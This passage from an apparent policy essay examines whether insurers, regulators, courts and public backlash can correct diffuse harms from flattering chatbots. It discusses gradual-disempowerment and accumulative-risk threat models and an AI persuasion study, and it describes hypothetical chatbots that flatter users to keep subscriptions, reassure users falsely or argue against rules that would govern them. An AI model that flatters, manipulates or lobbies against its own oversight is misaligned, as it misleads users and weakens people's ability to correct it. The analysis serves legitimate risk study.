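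W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion, though cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, according to Jones Day (2026). Berkley, AIG and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims over AI systems such as chatbots, S&P Global reports. By July more insurers were applying to use the standard exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A few companies see an opportunity instead, including Testudo, a start-up that has begun to offer cover for AI.

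Insurers are probably cautious in part because many customers can suffer a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average yearly payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion.

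The exclusions make AI riskier for businesses to use, which may encourage some of them to be careful. But they do little to reward safer chatbots. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the standard wording defines generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, so the exclusions apply equally to carefully tested chatbots and carelessly built ones.

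Even an insurer willing to cover AI would learn almost nothing about diffuse harm, because it learns from claims. In the earlier example, too few users would sue for an insurer to offer a discount that made up for the subscriptions the developer would lose by removing the flattery. If nobody sued, the flattering chatbot would look as safe to the insurer as a candid one.

Health insurers are better placed to notice some of this harm, because they pay for treatment whether or not the patient blames anyone. In the example of the reassuring chatbot, late diagnoses rose from 10,000 to 12,000 among a million users. An insurer would have records of those illnesses but would not know which patients had consulted a chatbot. It could ask its members and compare users with non-users. By the formula given earlier, it would need about 43,000 people in each group, which a large insurer could manage, and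 it would have to allow for other differences between the groups. The insurer could not change the chatbot itself, but it would have a financial reason to look for the harm and to publish what it found.

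## Whether AI weakens the institutions that do the correcting

Regulators, courts and insurers may all be slow to correct an agreeable chatbot, but they can still do it eventually. If a regulator needs 12 years to deal with a fault, the delay is the same whether a thousand people use the chatbot or the whole country does. In the most worrying version of the outpacing view, however, AI reduces the ability of voters, courts, agencies and reporters to respond, so the correction lag grows as the harm does.

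The earlier example of a fast-spreading technology shows how much difference this could make. The remedy arrived after 12 years, by which time exposure had reached 7.8 population-years. Think of those 12 years as a fixed amount of work, and suppose that institutions work more slowly as more people use the technology. If they lose a fraction *k* of their capacity once everybody uses it, they finish after *T* years, where

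*T* − *k* × *E*(*T*) = 12

and *E*(*T*) is the exposure up to that time. The values of *k* in the table are invented.

| Capacity lost when everyone uses the technology | Correction lag | Cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 7.8 population-years |
| A quarter | 14.6 years | 10.4 population-years |
| Half | 19.8 years | 15.6 population-years |
| Nine tenths | 82 years | 78 population-years |
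| All | The remedy never arrives | No limit |

In the last row, institutions complete only about four years' worth of work before nearly everyone is using the technology, and then they stop. If the technology spreads slowly, losing half their capacity at full use would delay the remedy by only about four months, because few people use the technology in the first 12 years.

These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no published value for *k*. The value could even be negative if AI makes investigators more productive or if people become angry enough to demand faster action.

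### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI might reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because the systems can't run without human work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

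Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and strikes would no longer worry employers. Boycotts would also put less pressure on companies as consumers' share of spending fell.

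Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This roughly limited how harmful customs could become. AI can write, select and spread material without that limit, and can try new versions much faster than people can. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and social media propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues fear that societies will have less time to build resistance to AI companions or skilful propaganda bots.

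Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and need most people to obey the law willingly, so even a dictator has some reason to keep the public content. States funded by oil revenue have less reason to listen to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, whereas an automated security force might not.

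The state can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which bring more favourable laws and then more profit. Tobacco companies used their money in this way for decades.

Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages, but citizens would rely on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI would also gain more control over what they read and hear. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, as long as each company and ministry adopts whatever helps it compete.

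Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process may undermine the usual ways society changes course. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons. They propose measures of lost influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but do not report any measurements. The economic part of this process also seems a long way off, since American workers used AI in only 6.3 per cent of their working hours in spring 2026.

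A milder version needs much less automation. Suppose an AI developer pays 2 per cent of a small country's taxes and threatens to leave over a rule against flattery by AI systems. The finance ministry could probably ignore the threat. If the developer paid 30 per cent, the same threat might stop the rule, even though every citizen still had a vote and every official was still human.

### A series of crises

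Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this with an electricity grid, where the failure of one power station can overload others. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

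In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people would see one crisis after another. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy might be booming and crime falling while people lost their influence. Institutions would have a better chance of responding to Kasirzadeh's crises, because people can investigate harms they can see. She allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall.

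Her hypothesis also gives a reason to take minor harms seriously. If agreeable chatbots left people slightly more certain that they were right and slightly less willing to make amends, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, those people might cooperate less well in the next emergency. Nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to do this.

### Can AI persuade better than people?

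Both accounts assume that AI can influence what large numbers of people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

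The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The table shows the change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
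|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment while the others pool several. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

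Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think the unrestricted AI won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims, well over twice as many as the coached debaters, and did no better than them.

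Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An AI defending the safety of chatbots with false statistics might therefore persuade people about as well as one using true statistics.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

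Most of the effect on opinions then faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

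### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They defended this prediction and a similar one about forecasting in their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that forecasting is unlike chess, where fast computation gives AI a decisive advantage. But speed was clearly an advantage in the persuasion experiments.

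Hackenburg's results contradict the claim that AI can't beat skilled people at persuasion, but they don't settle the narrower question of whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind about a government policy isn't acting against your own interest, and although giving 20 pence to charity costs you something, many people are glad to do it. A proper test would measure whether AI could get people to do something they would later regret, such as buying a bad insurance policy, but it would be hard to run ethically.

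Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind teams of people with simple software, but the debaters worked alone, could not paste in prepared text and could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a file of prepared arguments might have narrowed the gap.

### From changing minds to weakening institutions

An AI that wins arguments with volunteers doesn't necessarily weaken an institution. In court, the opposing lawyer can answer each claim, and the judge can take weeks to check them. A regulator can ask for the data. Voters have less protection, and political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with them, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

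The number of voters an AI reaches may matter more than how well it argues. Suppose that 10 million people vote on a law against flattery by AI, and that 51 per cent would support it if nobody campaigned. Opponents persuade 5 per cent of the voters to have one long conversation with an AI. If 2 in 100 of them switch from yes to no and don't switch back, 10,000 votes change and the law still passes. Now suppose instead that 60 per cent of voters already use a chatbot that argues against the law when they ask about it. If 2 in 100 of them switch, 120,000 votes change and the law fails.

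A company that runs a popular chatbot could therefore have more influence than a campaign that has to find its own audience. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write that power may go to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone has equal access to it. The supplier decides which positions its model will argue for. So far this is only a possibility, and fears of widespread election manipulation had not come true by 2025.

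### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies can also delay a correction in older ways, through lobbying and political spending. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in pledges to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

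A developer can easily justify this kind of spending. On the earlier invented figures, spending $20 million to delay a rule against flattery for a year would protect $200 million in subscriptions. The delay would cost users $1.5 billion, but that is only $5 for each person who asks for advice, and hardly anyone would join a campaign over that. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose.

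AI companies don't all want the same AI policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Political spending does not always succeed, either. The Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws that several technology companies had wanted.

Lobbying by AI companies is mostly evidence that institutions will be slow in the usual way, since the makers of leaded petrol also resisted regulation for decades. It would support the stronger claim that AI weakens these institutions if the companies' political power kept growing as more people used their products.

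Expectations about AI may already have weakened some agencies. An essay on AI as a social technology, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cautiously suggests that claims about human-level AI were one influence on the Trump administration's sweeping cuts to federal agencies, though the administration had other motives. An agency that loses investigators has fewer people to look into chatbots, even if the software that was supposed to replace those investigators doesn't work.

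### More material to check

AI also makes it easy to produce documents that somebody else has to read. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judges in many countries have since dealt with similar filings. Each one wastes the time of clerks and opposing lawyers, although an invented decision is fairly easy to expose and courts can punish whoever cited it.

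Public consultations are easy to flood because anyone can send a comment, and this was a problem before chatbots. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted 7.7 million supporting the opposite position.

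Many fake comments in 2017 used repeated wording, which helped investigators find them. Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health coverage in Idaho. His comments were more than half of those the government received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

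Suppose an agency proposes a rule on flattery and receives 2,000 comments. An official who spends ten minutes on each will finish in about two months. If a campaign sent 200,000 comments, all worded differently, the same official would need more than 18 years to read them at that pace. The agency would have to ignore most of them, hire many more people or use software to read them.

Newsrooms face a smaller version of the same problem. In August 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles published under the name Margaux Blanchard, a freelance writer who appeared not to exist and whose work was probably written by AI. Editors now have to spend more time checking who their contributors are, and many local newsrooms have few staff left to do it. These examples show that AI adds to the work of institutions, but not that the extra work has delayed any correction.

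### The missing backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He says each change in their scenarios reinforces the next. He thinks they leave out the reactions that would counteract these changes, as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm.

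People respond to what they expect a technology to do to them, so they may act before anyone has proved it harmful. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. For diffuse harms this could save a lot of time, because people could mobilise before the harm is detected and attributed to AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won limits on its use within a year of ChatGPT's release, long before economists could measure AI's effect on their jobs.

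Jedlička expects conflict to grow if AI puts many people out of work. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. They could face a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or relationships depend on AI.

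He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and AI will spread through them at different speeds. These differences would also help researchers, who could compare a country that restricted flattering chatbots with one that did not.

Closer contact with AI could make people more supportive of it or more hostile to it. Some will become attached to an AI companion and defend it, while others will resent being told what to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen even if that AI never arrived.

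The formula at the start of this section can include a backlash that speeds institutions up. If institutions worked 50% faster once everyone used the technology, the lag would fall from 12 years to 9.4 and exposure from 7.8 population-years to 5.2. That is a useful reduction, but the backlash would still come after most people had started using the technology.

Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive people are in these scenarios. Kasirzadeh includes citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account the government responds by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that people might not, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains in any detail how such a struggle would go, or why the public would usually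 lose.

His examples don't show that the public would win in time. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape the next one. He allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. A society could miss all three deadlines for correction before then.

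### Which reaction is stronger so far

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Concern does not always lead to organised pressure, and Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

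Governments do not seem to have become slower as chatbots have spread, judging by Florida's early lawsuit against OpenAI and New York's ban on chatbots flattering children. This is evidence against the idea that AI has greatly weakened governments so far, at least at the state level. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI still does only a small part of most people's work.

The backlash has also concentrated on harms that people can see, such as lost jobs and children's deaths. Slightly poor career advice is unlikely to provoke protests. When users enjoy a fault, the first people to organise may be those who oppose fixing it. The people who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o behaved much like Jedlička's loyalists, and they got their way within days.

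AI can also make institutions faster. In 2023 *The New York Times* used it to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, and reporters then checked the results by hand. Rowe and colleagues' search of Reddit posts would also have been far too large for a team of human readers. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and said it had identified nearly the same themes as officials had.

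Tools like these could handle a flood of comments, but they might miss the first reports of a new diffuse harm, which matter most and are by definition rare. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones. They can also do badly on anything new, and may give no sign of it.

An agency could protect itself by having officials read a random sample of complaints. Suppose it receives 100,000 a year, and 200 of them describe the same new harm but the software files them under other headings. Officials who read 2,000 complaints chosen at random would find about four of the 200 on average, and would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. The reading would take about two months a year for one person, who would have to remember earlier complaints to notice that later ones described the same harm.
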